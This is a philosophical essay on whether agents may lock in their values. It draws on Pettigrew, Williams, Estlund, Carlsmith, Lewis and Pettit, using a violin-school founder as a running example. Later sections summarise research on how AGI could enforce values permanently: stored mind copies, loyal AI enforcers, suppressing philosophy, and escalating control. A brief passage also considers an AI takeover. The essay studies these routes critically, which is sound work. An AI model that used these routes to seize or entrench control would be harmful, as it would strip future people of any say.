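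*Expecting the Unexpected* (2015), a reply to Paul, argues that people can estimate the value of experiences they have never had, and that major life decisions are hard for other, familiar reasons. That seems a fair answer to the worry about ignorance. Someone could find out how parents similar to her feel about having had children, but she would still have to decide whose feelings should count. The philosopher Bykvist, who also discusses Paul's work, describes a choice between consulting the career-driven person you are and the family-oriented person you expect to become.

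Richard Pettigrew thinks you should consult both. He summarises his book's argument in the blog post *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021). He treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves, in which the present self decides on behalf of the others. Future selves have a claim because the decision affects them. Past selves may have one too, if they made sacrifices that put the present self where it is. Pettigrew lets the present self give its own values somewhat more weight, and doesn't think duty determines the exact weights.

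For example, suppose someone scores a child-free life at 6 and parenthood at 4, but would score parenthood at 9 if she became a parent. If she stays child-free, she will still score that life at 6. If she gives her present and later selves equal weight, parenthood scores higher, because the average of 4 and 9 is 6.5. If she gives her present self more than 60 per cent of the weight, the child-free life scores higher.

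This shows how an agent might rationally choose a goal that it now ranks lower, but it gives an odd advantage to selves that are easily pleased. If a drug would make her rate sitting in an empty room at 100, taking it would score far above her other options, much as the hedonistic agent of Everitt and colleagues prefers the easiest goal it can find. An agent that chooses its future selves can choose ones that will approve of whatever it does. Pettigrew could give very little weight to the drug-produced self, but he would need a reason to treat it differently from the self who becomes a parent.

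A similar question arises about past selves. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, considers people who lose their former values in the later stages of dementia. We don't ordinarily judge what is good for someone by what she used to care about, but many people are somewhat inclined to do so in cases of dementia, perhaps because the change didn't result from argument or experience.

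The philosopher Agnes Callard offers a different account of how someone can move towards a value she doesn't yet hold. In *Can We Change Values?*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting with Robin Hanson, she distinguishes valuing something from merely believing it is valuable. She is glad that square dancing exists but has no interest in it. Someone who valued it would also tend to form desires about it, such as wanting to go dancing.

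Callard calls the process of crossing that gap aspiration. Nora Ammann's essay on how people's values change, *1. Premise one* (2023), summarises the idea. An aspirant acts on what Callard calls proleptic reasons, which rest on an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good". The founder might go to cello recitals because she suspects she is missing something. She doesn't love the cello yet, so she isn't acting on the new value, and her love of the violin doesn't explain why she goes.

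Hume's dilemma arises again here. Perhaps she always wanted to love whatever music is worth loving, and the cello is only a means to that. If so, her original value system already contained a reason to change its own terminal goals, and judging it perfect wouldn't have prevented her from improving them. If she had no such wish, her partial sense of the cello's worth still seems to have guided her. Callard's account describes well how many people come to love things, but it wouldn't help a paperclip maximiser, which has no inkling of any other good and nothing to make it curious.

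Ammann distrusts the habit of explaining every change in what a person wants by a deeper value that stayed the same. Such an explanation works for someone who wants a yellow box because they believe it contains chocolates, and loses interest on finding it empty. They still like chocolates as much as before. When a man comes to love poetry, one could likewise say that he only ever wanted pleasure and has found another source of it. But that explanation would fit whatever he came to love, so it can't predict that he will love poetry rather than jazz. The argument for locking in terminal values at the first opportunity relies on this habit, because it treats every apparent case of moral learning as a change in instrumental values.

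Ammann's own argument for real change starts from the limits of human minds. Nobody begins with a complete picture of the world, so people encounter situations towards which they have no attitude and must form one. Modern contraception changed attitudes to marriage and the role of women, and artificial wombs could unsettle ideas about parenthood in ways no one can predict. An unamendable value system would offer no guidance in such new situations unless someone extended it.

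Accepting that values change doesn't mean accepting every change, and Ammann separates legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. One plausible test is to judge a change by how it came about, regardless of the values it produced. Suppose the cellist wins the founder over by playing for her every week, on visits the founder can end whenever she likes. Now suppose the cellist gets the same result by putting a drug in the founder's tea. The founder ends up loving the cello either way, but someone who cared for neither instrument could still object to the drug. The founder can therefore judge changes in her values without assuming that either instrument is better.

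The test is harder to apply to voluntary changes that can't be stopped halfway, such as becoming a parent. If people must be able to back out, then even this ordinary change fails the test. It may also fail if people only have to know what they are choosing, since Paul's argument suggests that first-time parents don't. The distinction between persuasion and drugging is therefore clear enough to use, but it doesn't settle every case.

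### What a Roman would think of moral progress

People today commonly believe that values have improved since ancient Rome. Williams points out that the Romans also thought they had made progress. They owned slaves and crucified people, but they prided themselves on being civilised because, unlike the barbarians, they had abolished human sacrifice. Williams regards that as genuine progress, but the Romans failed to see how much more remained to be made.

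A Roman senator who visited a modern city might conclude that values had declined for two thousand years. He could see fathers without authority, temples without worshippers and a people who had given up their conquests. We call the same change progress, but, as Forethought pointed out, that change produced the standards we judge it by. Even if values changed at random, they would seem to have improved, because each generation would find recent ancestors more like itself than distant ones. Belief in moral progress could therefore be another case of self-endorsement.

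Some of the change corrects errors that the senator would recognise as errors. If he defends slavery by claiming that slaves can't reason, evidence can show that he is wrong by his own standard. Williams describes how much of moral improvement depends on such discoveries. If it is wrong to kill self-aware beings needlessly, people still have to learn that dolphins are self-aware, that certain nets kill them, and how to feed everyone without those nets.

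But a senator who thinks that conquered people forfeit their freedom may have no facts wrong. Pointing out an inconsistency won't necessarily help either. A Roman who condemned human sacrifice but approved of crucifying slaves could become consistent by giving up crucifixion or by bringing back sacrifice. Only the first looks like progress to us, but consistency alone gives him no reason to prefer it.

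A better test would be whether the senator himself would approve of the change after learning more and thinking longer. If he would come to prefer our values on reflection, and we wouldn't come to prefer his, that asymmetry would be evidence of progress, since it uses the earlier standard as well as the later one. But it is hard to decide what counts as reflection. Pettigrew mentions research by the psychologist Anat Bardi suggesting that emigrants' values shift to fit the society they move to. If the senator came to share a modern city's values after living there for twenty years, he might simply have adapted to his surroundings, just as a modern visitor who spent twenty years in Rome might get used to crucifixions.

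Nobody can run the experiment in both directions, but Roman slaves provide some evidence. Rome had a great many of them, and a slave didn't need modern values to think that his own enslavement was bad. So when we say that a Roman would call abolition a decline, we are treating the senators' view as the view of all Romans. The slaves' objection supports the modern view of slavery better than our own approval does, because it comes from people who lived under the older values. It is still limited evidence, since a man can hate being a slave and hope to own slaves himself.

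Williams relies on moral truth and says he is writing mainly for fellow moral realists. If there are moral truths, progress means getting closer to them, and the senator can be wrong however satisfied he is. We can be wrong too, and feeling that we have improved doesn't show that we have moved closer to those truths.

This matters for Williams's inductive argument that we are probably making terrible moral mistakes now. Almost every earlier society had appalling moral blind spots while believing its values were right. Our position is much like theirs, so we probably have such blind spots too. He adds that a generation with no moral blind spots would probably have parents who had very few, but his own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted.

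Williams can use present values to establish that the earlier societies were wrong and still conclude that present values are probably mistaken. This may seem to undermine his premise, but he needs only the values we have most reason to be sure of, such as the wrongness of crucifying people, and can allow that some of the others are mistaken. Another version of the argument doesn't assume that anyone in particular was wrong. Confident societies have contradicted one another on serious moral questions, so if those questions have right answers, many of these societies must have got some of them wrong. That is a reason not to put p near 1, and a senator could accept it as readily as we can.

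Williams admits that the possible catastrophes he lists all disappear for an anti-realist. A similar possibility returns if the standard is what people would value on reflection, because a society can be wrong about that too, and its confidence is no better a guide to what they would value.

A person who rejects every such standard can still lock in her values. She can say that later values would be different from hers but no better or worse, and that she prefers her own. But she can then call her values an improvement on the senator's only in the sense in which he could call his an improvement on hers. He would have had as good a reason to lock in the values of Rome, including slavery and crucifixion, as she has to lock in hers.

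## Would having good values give anyone the right to decide for others?

Suppose the founder of the violin school reasoned soundly and is right that children live better lives if they learn the violin, while the bandmaster is wrong about brass. Her claim then rests on more than her own ranking. Step 4 looks stronger, since somebody's values will shape the school and hers are the good ones.

### Being right and being in charge

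The political philosopher David Estlund calls this inference the expert/boss fallacy. In *Democratic Authority* (2007), he accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others what should happen, but he denies that knowing better gives them any right to rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows far more than her patient about his gallbladder, but her right to take it out comes mainly from his consent.

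Estlund distinguishes authority from legitimacy. Authority is the moral power to create duties by giving commands. Commands are legitimate if the process that produced them makes it morally permissible to issue and enforce them. The founder needs both authority and legitimacy, because she wants later trustees to have a duty to follow her charter and wants a court to enforce it if they refuse.

She needs a further premise to get from knowledge to either of these. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), a post in an online debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, Estlund considers the obvious one, that whoever knows best may make and enforce the laws. Then, to find out whether Catholics had a right to rule, we would only need to decide whether Catholicism is correct. If Catholics were powerful enough, only they would have to decide. The premise was meant to give power to people who are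 right, but in practice it would favor anyone who is strong and believes they are right, so a value system's approval of itself would settle the matter after all.

Estlund proposes that moral or political expertise justifies authority only if a wide range of people could accept the claim to expertise, including many whose views are false. He gives no weight to the objections of people who oppose a political arrangement because they want to subordinate others or think their race should rule. The bandmaster's objection does have weight, even though he is wrong about the trumpet in this example.

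Estlund defends letting a false view defeat a true one, which may seem perverse, by pointing out that there are also truths about justification. One of them may be that a justification has to be acceptable to some people who are mistaken. He acknowledges that this makes his position consistent but doesn't prove it. Still, most people already believe something like it. Few atheists think that if the Pope were correct about God, the police could rightly force them to attend Mass.

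In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Caplan replied that an accurate "because I know best" is a more satisfactory answer than an accurate "because there are more of us". He also suspected that appealing to general acceptability came close to a circular defense of democracy.

He has a point about numbers, and Estlund doesn't rest his case on them. If only fairness mattered, a coin flip would do as well as an election, since it gives everyone equal influence by giving no one any. Estlund prefers the model of a jury trial. After a proper trial, a jailer has a duty, within limits, to hold a convicted prisoner even if the jury got it wrong, and the neighbors have a duty not to punish a man it acquitted. Trials create these duties partly because they tend to find the truth. Good judgement therefore matters to authority, but as a feature of a procedure that people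 with different views can accept. The founder's wisdom might earn her a seat on the board and a careful hearing there, but it wouldn't give her the final say forever.

*Authority and Expertise* offers a way to justify authority that doesn't depend on general acceptability. An expert's authority can make up for other people's unreliability, but only if choosing whom to obey doesn't require much the same judgment they lack. A parent who can't judge violin technique may still do well to obey a good teacher, because she can ask other families and listen to the pupils. It is harder to see how this could work for terminal values, because someone who can't tell good values from bad ones will have similar trouble telling which would-be ruler has good values.

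### Ranking worlds and treating people

An axiology is a way of ranking whole worlds from better to worse. Step 1 supplies one, but a ranking of worlds doesn't by itself determine what anyone may do to the people in them.

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith compares two cases. If five people break into your house to kill you, you may kill all five if there is no other way to survive. If you are dying and can reach the hospital in time only by running over five people on the road, you may not do so. Killing the five would leave five people dead and you alive in both cases, so an axiology that only counts lives scores the outcomes equally. The killing is permissible only in the first case because the five are trying to kill you.

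Carlsmith's main example is a gentler version of "Clippy", the paperclip maximiser. He imagines a sect of humans who like paperclips. They obey the law, treat their neighbors kindly, and spend their own money on paperclips, which they store in the garage. Other people on the street collect stamps or listen to noise music. By ordinary liberal standards, nobody else has the right to interfere with the sect's hobby.

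He calls a wish to stop them a meddling preference, meaning a preference about what other people do with what is properly theirs. The founder has one if she wants the bandmaster's daughter to give up the trumpet. She may be right that the girl would be happier with a violin, and she may say so, but she isn't entitled to go into the girl's bedroom and swap the instruments. Axiologies tend to be meddling because they cover the whole world, including what belongs to other people.

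Carlsmith then considers a harder version of his example. The people who like paperclips are cleverer and better organised than everyone else, and they slowly grow rich and influential through honest trade and open persuasion. Eventually they will own most of the future's resources and turn them into paperclips. Everyone else keeps their rights and a share that is very large by present standards.

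Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, so by his own standards, tolerating it means accepting a great loss. But he won't treat the sect like an invading army. He distinguishes between defending people against aggressors, competing with someone who wants different things while everyone's rights are secure, and becoming an aggressor to get what one prefers. He compares the second to two countries racing to settle uninhabited land. If a difference in values were enough to justify force, there would be either constant fighting or a world in which everyone had the same values, probably as a result of fighting.

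Carlsmith does not extend his tolerance to cruelty. He thinks nobody may torture a child, even in their own home, keep a private torture chamber, or own suffering slaves. He contrasts two alien civilisations. In one, the inhabitants only make paperclips, feeling little pleasure and no pain, and he thinks a powerful human visitor should mostly leave them alone. The other has something like factory farming, and preventing the suffering might justify interference. He observes that in cases like these, the outsider often crosses one boundary to stop somebody from violating another boundary inside it.

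He admits that this position isn't neutral, because people will have to use their own values to decide when a thing belongs to someone, whether wild animals have rights to their territory, and whether rich paperclip lovers should pay taxes to help poor staple lovers. The founder might then declare that raising a child without the violin is a form of cruelty and that she may therefore step in.

Estlund's requirement helps to close it. People who disagree about almost everything else can accept a ban on torturing children, and Estlund would disqualify the objections of most who can't. But the bandmaster, the cellist and most parents would reject a ban on trumpets, for reasons that aren't vicious.

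### Help that leaves nothing to steer

A ruler with good values might avoid force and just help people. In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky asks what could be wrong with that. He imagines an extremely powerful AI that wants you to make at least $1,000,000. It predicts you will make $999,750 on your own, so it hands you $250 and leaves.

You seem to have done 99.975 per cent of the work, but the AI would have given you the whole million if it had foreseen that you would do nothing. One comparison is an AI that gives you a million dollars whatever you do.

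| What the AI does | Your total if you work | Your total if you do nothing | Difference your work makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives nothing | $999,750 | $0 | $999,750 |
| Tops you up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Gives you $1,000,000 in any case | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $999,750 |

The $250 gift is far smaller, but it is part of a policy under which your work changes nothing. Yudkowsky concludes that the second AI helps more and interferes less. He thinks many people want not to be optimised "too hard by an outside agent", and that a benevolent AI should respect this wish even though it concerns how the result comes about as well as the result. This wish doesn't apply to everything; he wouldn't mind who cured cancer, for example, as long as somebody did.

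He also worries that people who can rely on being rescued may stop trying, like some children who grow up with hundred-million-dollar trust funds. His tentative solution is to improve the rules of the world and otherwise leave people alone. He got the idea from learning that courts follow precedent to make the law predictable, so that people can plan their lives around it.

The founder could deprive her trustees of influence in the same way without an unamendable clause. Suppose she could predict how every candidate would vote for the rest of his life, and appointed only those who would always choose the violin. The trustees would debate and vote freely, but the violin would win every time, because she would have appointed someone else in place of any candidate who would ever favor the guitar.

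### People not yet born

Consent, juries and general acceptability all depend on people already having their own views. A generation that could choose its descendants' values would also be choosing the views by which those descendants would judge it. C. S. Lewis discussed this possibility in his book *The Abolition of Man*, which Carlsmith examines in *On the abolition of man*.

C. S. Lewis argues that what we call humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others, especially of earlier generations over later ones. He imagines this power becoming complete when one generation learns to give its descendants whatever values it likes. A few hundred people, whom he calls the conditioners, would then rule billions not yet born. Later generations might have wonderful machines, but the conditioners would already have determined how those generations would use them.

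Teachers have always tried to shape their pupils, but C. S. Lewis says that in the past they considered themselves bound by the morality they taught. He compares them to old birds teaching young ones to fly. The conditioners would be more like a poultry-keeper, who raises birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. In his example, a Roman father tells his son that it is noble to die for one's country. If the father believes this is objectively true, he is sharing what he knows, but if he merely finds it useful for young men to think so, he is conditioning the boy.

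C. S. Lewis argues that the conditioners can't consult conscience about which kind of conscience to create, because they see conscience itself as something they manufacture. That leaves only their impulses to guide them, and everyone who comes later will live under the impulses of people long dead. He concludes that rule can avoid being tyranny only if ruler and ruled are both bound by an objective morality.

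Even if he is right, this isn't enough to support step 4. He treats objective morality as necessary for rightful rule, but a ruler who met that condition could still do wrong. Carlsmith points out that knowing the one true set of values wouldn't entitle someone to pin everybody down and alter their brains until they agreed. Similarly, Christians can believe that Christianity is true and still oppose the Inquisition.

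Carlsmith also rejects the claim that choosing values for other people is tyranny unless there are moral truths. C. S. Lewis shows at most that it would be frightening if there were no objective morality, which is no evidence that it exists. His argument also applies to ordinary parents as well as to the conditioners. A mother who teaches a small child to share can't first ask whether the child would approve on reflection, because the child doesn't yet have settled values to reflect with. She has to choose some values for him. If Lewis were right, an anti-realist would have to regard all child-rearing as tyranny.

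He thinks the conditioners needn't run out of standards either. A person who could make herself love cruelty can decide against it because she now loves kindness. She judges a proposed change to her values by the values she already has, just as an agent uses its current utility function, U0, to evaluate a new one.

### Alice and Bob

Carlsmith's positive case starts with a thought experiment in which a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who wants only paperclips. You choose to divert it to a different button, which will instead create Bob, who loves joy and beauty and would be very glad to exist.

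C. S. Lewis seems committed to saying that you have enslaved Bob, since you chose his values. Carlsmith disagrees, because Bob had no earlier wishes to override and likes the ones he has. If you had instead rewired Alice's brain to make her care about joy, you would have overridden wishes she already had. Carlsmith adds, following Parfit, that nearly all our influence over distant generations is like your influence on Bob, because what we do now changes which people will exist.

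The distinction is useful but isn't enough on its own. Replacing a person is morally very different from never creating her, but Carlsmith warns that ethical theories built on this difference tend to run into trouble. People also influence each other's terminal values all the time, through friendship, art and argument, without creating anyone. For those cases Carlsmith relies on norms about consent and method, like those that allow the cellist's weekly visits and rule out putting a drug in the founder's tea.

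Suppose Bob will have a machine that can make either joy or paperclips. You create him because you know he will use it to make joy, and he does. Carlsmith says Bob still chooses freely, because he can think for as long as he likes, nobody is threatening him, and he could make paperclips if he wanted to. If you discovered that some powerful being had created you because your values suited its plans, you would be just as able to leave your job and join a circus as you were yesterday.

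This is a version of compatibilism, the view that a choice can be free even though it has causes. On this view, your freedom in choosing Bob doesn't make him any less free. Carlsmith applies it here because everyone's values have causes. If Bob is a slave because his values have a cause, then so is a person whose values came from genes, weather and luck.

Someone who thinks free choices can't have causes will reject this, but on that view no generation is free and the conditioners aren't to blame. For everyone else, it is a good answer to the charge that Bob is a slave, but it doesn't show that his maker did nothing wrong. Carlsmith describes a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, all deeply loyal to his regime. He regards this as tyranny over the future, even though every copy is glad to exist and the dictator hasn't altered anyone who was already there.

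### Kind masters

Carlsmith lists several ways that creating people with chosen values can go wrong. The people created may resent their values, others may object to their existence, or the maker may later reject the values he chose. But the dictator's copies don't resent their values, and he may never change his mind. The republican tradition in political philosophy, which goes back to ancient Rome, has a more direct explanation of what is wrong in his case.

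Republican political theorists define freedom as the absence of domination. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that one agent dominates another in a choice if it has the power to interfere more or less at will, even if it never does. Interfering means removing, replacing or misrepresenting one of the options, or credibly threatening to do so. A Roman slave with an indulgent master might do as he pleased all day, but only because his master let him. Pettit's modern example is an employer who could fire a worker for her political opinions but chooses not to. Because she speaks only with the employer's permission, she isn't free to speak in the republican sense.

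On this view, the dictator dominates his copies as long as the regime can interfere with them as it likes, even though they are grateful and it never needs to use force. Pettit holds that people can even be dominated without knowing it and find out only afterwards.

The position is less clear once the dictator has died. In *Can We Rule the Future (and Does It Matter)?* (2021), Gosseries argues that one generation can't rule another that it never meets. Each generation bequeaths rules to the next, but he doesn't count this as ruling, because ruling also involves enforcing the rules, and the dead can't enforce anything. He imagines that Armenian law now requires a special commemoration in 2115 and another in 2215. If the Armenians of 2114 abolish the requirement, their ancestors can do nothing about it.

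If Gosseries is right, the founder won't rule the trustees of the next century. Her clause will bind them only because judges alive at the time choose to uphold it, and if anyone dominates the trustees, those judges do. But his argument depends on rulers being unable to enforce their decisions after they die. He doesn't discuss a case like MacAskill's example of an AI system that enforces a constitution indefinitely, which would remove that obstacle. The living couldn't repeal the constitution and would have nobody to persuade.

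It would also fit Pettit's definition poorly. The people who wrote the constitution are dead and no longer have a will, and the machine has to follow its instructions, so it can't interfere at will either. *Neorepublicanism and the Domination of Posterity* (2019) concludes that the idea of domination can coherently cover people whose lives never overlap, but only if republicans define it differently. Niko Kolodny, Pettit's main opponent, thinks the deeper wrong is subordination, or being set beneath another person. On his account, this requires a genuine relationship between the two people, which rules out the dead.

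Changing the definition seems better than accepting what it implies here. People who live under a power they can't check or remove are in a bad position, and it would be strange if the death of the only person who could have relented made them free.

Domination doesn't quite capture what C. S. Lewis feared. A generation that designed its descendants' values wouldn't need to enforce anything, because the descendants would want what it wanted. Bob's maker leaves all of Bob's options open and doesn't lie to him. The top-up in *Free to Optimize*, which always brought the worker's income to $1,000,000, comes closer. If Bob's maker would have created somebody else whenever he foresaw paperclips as the result, the result was going to be joy whoever he created. Bob has no complaint on his own behalf, since he would otherwise not have existed. But later people taken together have as little influence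 on the result as the worker had on that total.

Carlsmith replies to worries like this that if we don't choose the values of later generations, chance, natural selection or some other group of people will determine them. He sees no reason of principle to prefer any of these. That is a fair reply to someone who thinks we should have no influence over what our descendants care about. It gives little support to someone who wants to be the only influence, and Carlsmith doesn't use it that way. He thinks our generation is nowhere near ready for such decisions and should avoid irrevocable ones until it is much wiser.

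### If only outcomes count

A strict consequentialist would disagree, because on this view the right act is the one with the best outcome, and rights matter only as far as respecting them makes outcomes better. If the founder's control would give every later child a better life, the trustees' wish to decide for themselves matters only because of the effects of frustrating it. Carlsmith notes that a simple enough utilitarian can't distinguish creating Bob instead of Alice from brainwashing Alice until she resembles Bob, provided the resulting happiness is similar.

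This position is hard to dismiss when the stakes are very large. Many people who believe in rights think that rights give way at some point, so they might kill one person to save a million, though not to save five. Carlsmith observes that the far future can easily exceed such a threshold. Suppose, using invented figures, that a trillion people will live after us, and that seizing control would raise the chance that their lives go well from 50 per cent to 50.001 per cent. That would mean ten million more good lives on average, ten times the threshold. Someone who refuses to seize control has to explain why the trustees' rights should matter more than those lives.

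Even consequentialists often recommend keeping to ordinary rules when breaking one seems likely to do more good. People overrate their own judgement, power corrupts them, and others won't cooperate with someone who abandons an agreement whenever her calculations favor it. In the example, the case for a coup depends on a change of a thousandth of a percentage point. Nobody could estimate a coup's effect that precisely, and if the true figure is the same size but negative, the expected loss is as large as the hoped-for gain. Barrett and Schmidt, in *Longtermist political philosophy*, likewise find that concern for the far future conflicts less obviously with freedom, legitimacy and democracy than it first appears to.

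None of this guarantees that respecting rights will always have the best results. Carlsmith warns against blindly hoping that it will, because that would let people avoid facing the real losses that come with their principles. A consequentialist who could trust the figures would have to accept that the founder should take control.

But she would have only a permission, which is less than the argument's last step is meant to establish. If rights are only a means to better outcomes, "G deserves control" can only mean that control by G would have the best results. The founder would have to give up power as soon as someone else could do slightly better, whatever she had done to earn it. The consequentialist also has to say who works out the expected results. If the strongest party does, it only has to satisfy itself, like Estlund's Catholics.

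### When respect is one of the goals

So far, the limits on the founder have come from what she owes others. Her own values may also limit her, and if they do, the argument fails at step 3, before the question of her rights arises.

Carlsmith raises this question when discussing an old proposal of Yudkowsky's. A team of programmers could have an AI steer the future by the team's own values on reflection, but Yudkowsky advises them to give all of humanity a say, for reasons that include fairness and not being a jerk. This advice is puzzling for an anti-realist. If the programmers' values on reflection set the standard for what they should do, then consulting those values seems bound to give the right answer. If those values include fairness, the AI will act fairly, and if they don't, the programmers would be making a mistake by including everyone.

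Carlsmith answers that some choices can't be undone. If your mother is drowning and you stop to ask a genie what you should do, the genie may correctly tell you that you should have saved her, but by then she is dead. Similarly, people who take over the world to find out what they really value may discover that they valued not taking over the world. Many human values are about who may have power and how they may get it, so seizing power can violate those values even if the winner behaves wisely afterwards.

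The same can be true of the founder, who may prefer an amendable charter if she values her trustees' freedom to make up their own minds.

Whether this protects the trustees depends on how she cares about their freedom. If she wants to minimize coercion over the school's whole history, she might coerce one board of trustees to stop it from coercing ten later ones, so this goal can lead to as much meddling as any other. If she instead believes that she must not coerce trustees herself, she can't justify doing so by pointing to coercion elsewhere. Only the second view reliably blocks step 3, and even then she might make an exception if the stakes were high enough.

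A paperclip maximiser has no such scruple, so nothing in its goals keeps it from reaching step 3. The founder's respect for others doesn't require her to give way to the maximiser.

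## Would declining control leave the future to something worse?

If the founder of the violin school leaves her charter open, other people and pressures will decide what becomes of the school. The bandmaster may take over the board, a cheaper school may draw away the pupils, or the trustees may gradually move into the wedding business. This gives her a better reason to want control than her approval of her own goals does. She only has to think the charter is better than whatever would take its place, not that it is perfect.

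The same reasoning applies to the whole future, because something will shape it whether or not she does. Forethought thinks the future probably wouldn't be empty even if humans went extinct. It estimates a more than 50 per cent chance that another species would rebuild civilisation if people died out but most other mammals survived. If none did, it thinks there would still be about an even chance of aliens eventually settling this part of the universe.

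But the argument matters for the very long run only if control can last. If every regime falls within a few centuries, seizing power to keep out a bad ruler prevents at most a few centuries of harm.

### Storing, interpreting and enforcing values

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that once people have artificial general intelligence (AGI), an institution could pursue almost any set of values for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They mostly leave open whether anyone will use it this way.

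Past rulers failed to control the long-term future for reasons that might not apply to AI systems. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every Egyptian god except Aten, but the old practices gradually returned after his death. Invaders conquered the Aztec empire, and other regimes fell when their own soldiers turned on them. Loyal AI systems wouldn't age or mutiny, and a world government would have no foreign enemies. Ageing may matter less than the other threats. The paper cites an estimate by Anders Sandberg that the average dictator would rule only four years longer without it.

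The first task is to store the values. Nobody can find out what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought about new technologies, because they didn't write down enough of their views. An institution could instead store a whole mind, either a digital copy of a human brain or an AI system that had discussed many odd cases with the people whose values it was to preserve. To guard against corruption, it could keep several copies and go by the majority. Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance of containing an error at a given point. The majority will be wrong about once in 3,400 cases with three copies, and about once in 80 million with nine. The method works only if the errors are independent. An earthquake could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would spread them around the world.

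Someone then has to apply the stored values to new situations. AI systems learn as they work, and what they learn might change their values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting a fresh copy of the original mind for each hard case, telling it the facts and asking for a ruling. The institution could give several copies the facts in different orders and let them confer, and have less-informed copies check the better-informed ones for signs of change. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask them what the US Constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court. If the founder had such a system, a copy of her mind from the day she signed could rule on whether a boy of seventeen is a child. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that treating minds this way might wrong them.

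Enforcement requires the institution to start with uncontested military and economic dominance. It could then run loyal AI systems that far outnumber people. It would have to stop anyone else from building weapons of mass destruction, matching its strength, or settling parts of space beyond its reach.

All this assumes that people solve the alignment problem, meaning that they learn to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals they intend. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would probably solve the version it needs, given enough time. They are confident about storage and enforcement but less sure that the systems would stay faithful. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they can't rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years, because an institution that stayed on Earth could stop all progress.

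Aliens or the eventual exhaustion of usable resources could break the arrangement. A centralised world might also be unusually vulnerable to a cyberattack that spreads everywhere. Moral argument could be a threat too, since institutions that took philosophy seriously might all reach the same conclusions wherever they started. An institution that feared this could forbid philosophy, and so preserve even incoherent values. These methods therefore stop values from being improved as well as from being corrupted, which is a drawback for anyone who uses them and wants to know if she has made a mistake.

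### Takeover and competition

MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* made a similar possibility widely known. In passages quoted in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he argues that AGI could let a ruling ideology last as long as civilisation does, and that conquest may be the most likely way for one set of values to become dominant. He also describes a slower route, in which cultures that have more children, attract more immigrants or win more wars spread their values, whether or not those values are good. He fears that if nobody interferes, the ideologies that produce the strongest armies and try to eliminate competitors will suppress the rest. He therefore accepts that people need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, which he calls the lock-in paradox.

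Hanson objects that MacAskill conflates two processes. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world. In the other, nobody takes over, but competition gradually makes the fittest values the most common. Hanson thinks MacAskill gives little support for his dramatic claims about the first process. Immortality doesn't make anything dominant, since bacteria were until recently thought immortal and they compete fiercely. It doesn't keep values stable either. Cities and firms can outlive their members while changing what they stand for, and software still goes wrong over time even though it can be copied perfectly.

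These examples refute the idea that immortality is enough. They are weaker evidence against the more detailed proposal in *AGI and Lock-in*, because a city's leaders can't consult a fresh copy of its founders. But that proposal assumes that a dominant institution already exists, and Hanson doubts that one will arise. He thinks only one scenario comes close, in which a single AI system improves itself extremely fast and overpowers everyone, and he has long been sceptical of it.

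Hanson also doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much so far, and he doesn't expect it to in future. Competition may make values converge in the long run, but he guesses that they will converge much faster under central powers strong enough to regulate competition. MacAskill wants some such power, so that people can spend centuries reflecting before they do anything irreversible. Hanson thinks MacAskill underrates the danger that this power would become the permanent ruler MacAskill fears. The same warning applies to the founder, since any authority strong enough to keep worse values out of the school forever could also impose its own.

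The *Better Futures* essays consider the more general doubt that early choices might have no lasting effect, because human affairs have constantly changed. MacAskill answers that a roulette wheel is also unpredictable while it spins, yet the ball always settles in one slot. He thinks a government could reach permanent control in stages, a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Its leaders might first secure ten years in power, use those years to secure twenty more, and use the twenty to secure forty.

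A government's chance of keeping power over the long term depends on how fast its risk of losing power falls. If the risk is 10 per cent in every term, the government has about a 12 per cent chance of surviving twenty terms and will almost certainly lose power eventually. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves each term, the government has about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power.

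Finnveden and colleagues give another reason to expect that someone will succeed. If the world has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. A yearly chance of one in a thousand comes to 63 per cent over a thousand years and 99.995 per cent over ten thousand. People might work to reduce the yearly chance, but keeping it near zero forever would require something very stable.

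Forethought estimates that the variance in the future's value, or how widely the possible outcomes are spread, will shrink by about a third this century. It expects most of that to come from events other than extinction or an AI takeover. For example, whether the United States or China became the dominant power could affect how well the future went, even though the winner's system of government might later change a great deal. The estimate is a personal judgement and depends on AGI arriving within decades and driving explosive technological growth. Still, lasting control seems plausible enough that the founder can't dismiss the danger of a rival gaining it.

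### Five outcomes

Suppose the founder ranks five futures for her school by her own values. The scores are invented.

| Outcome | What happens to the school | Her score |
|---|---|---|
| Her own control | An unamendable charter keeps it teaching the violin | 100 |
| A rival's control | The bandmaster makes it teach only brass, forever | 0 |
| Drift | Nobody is in charge, and weddings crowd out most lessons | 20 |
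| Shared power | Both sit on the board, and neither can close the other's classes | 70 |
| A temporary hold | Her charter binds for twenty years, and then the trustees decide | 60 |

She is right that the bandmaster's control would be worse than hers. But his control scores below every other option in the table, so her fear of it is a reason to prevent it by any of the other four routes. To justify ruling in his place, she has to show that her control would be better than sharing control, after allowing for the losses and risks involved in getting it.

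The top score may be too high. If she values open inquiry, she loses something when her charter's guardians have to suppress arguments that might change their minds. *AGI and Lock-in* describes a related conflict for an institution that wants to keep power, do what its people want and leave their beliefs alone. If a new technology led the people to want a different government, the institution would have to give up one of the three.

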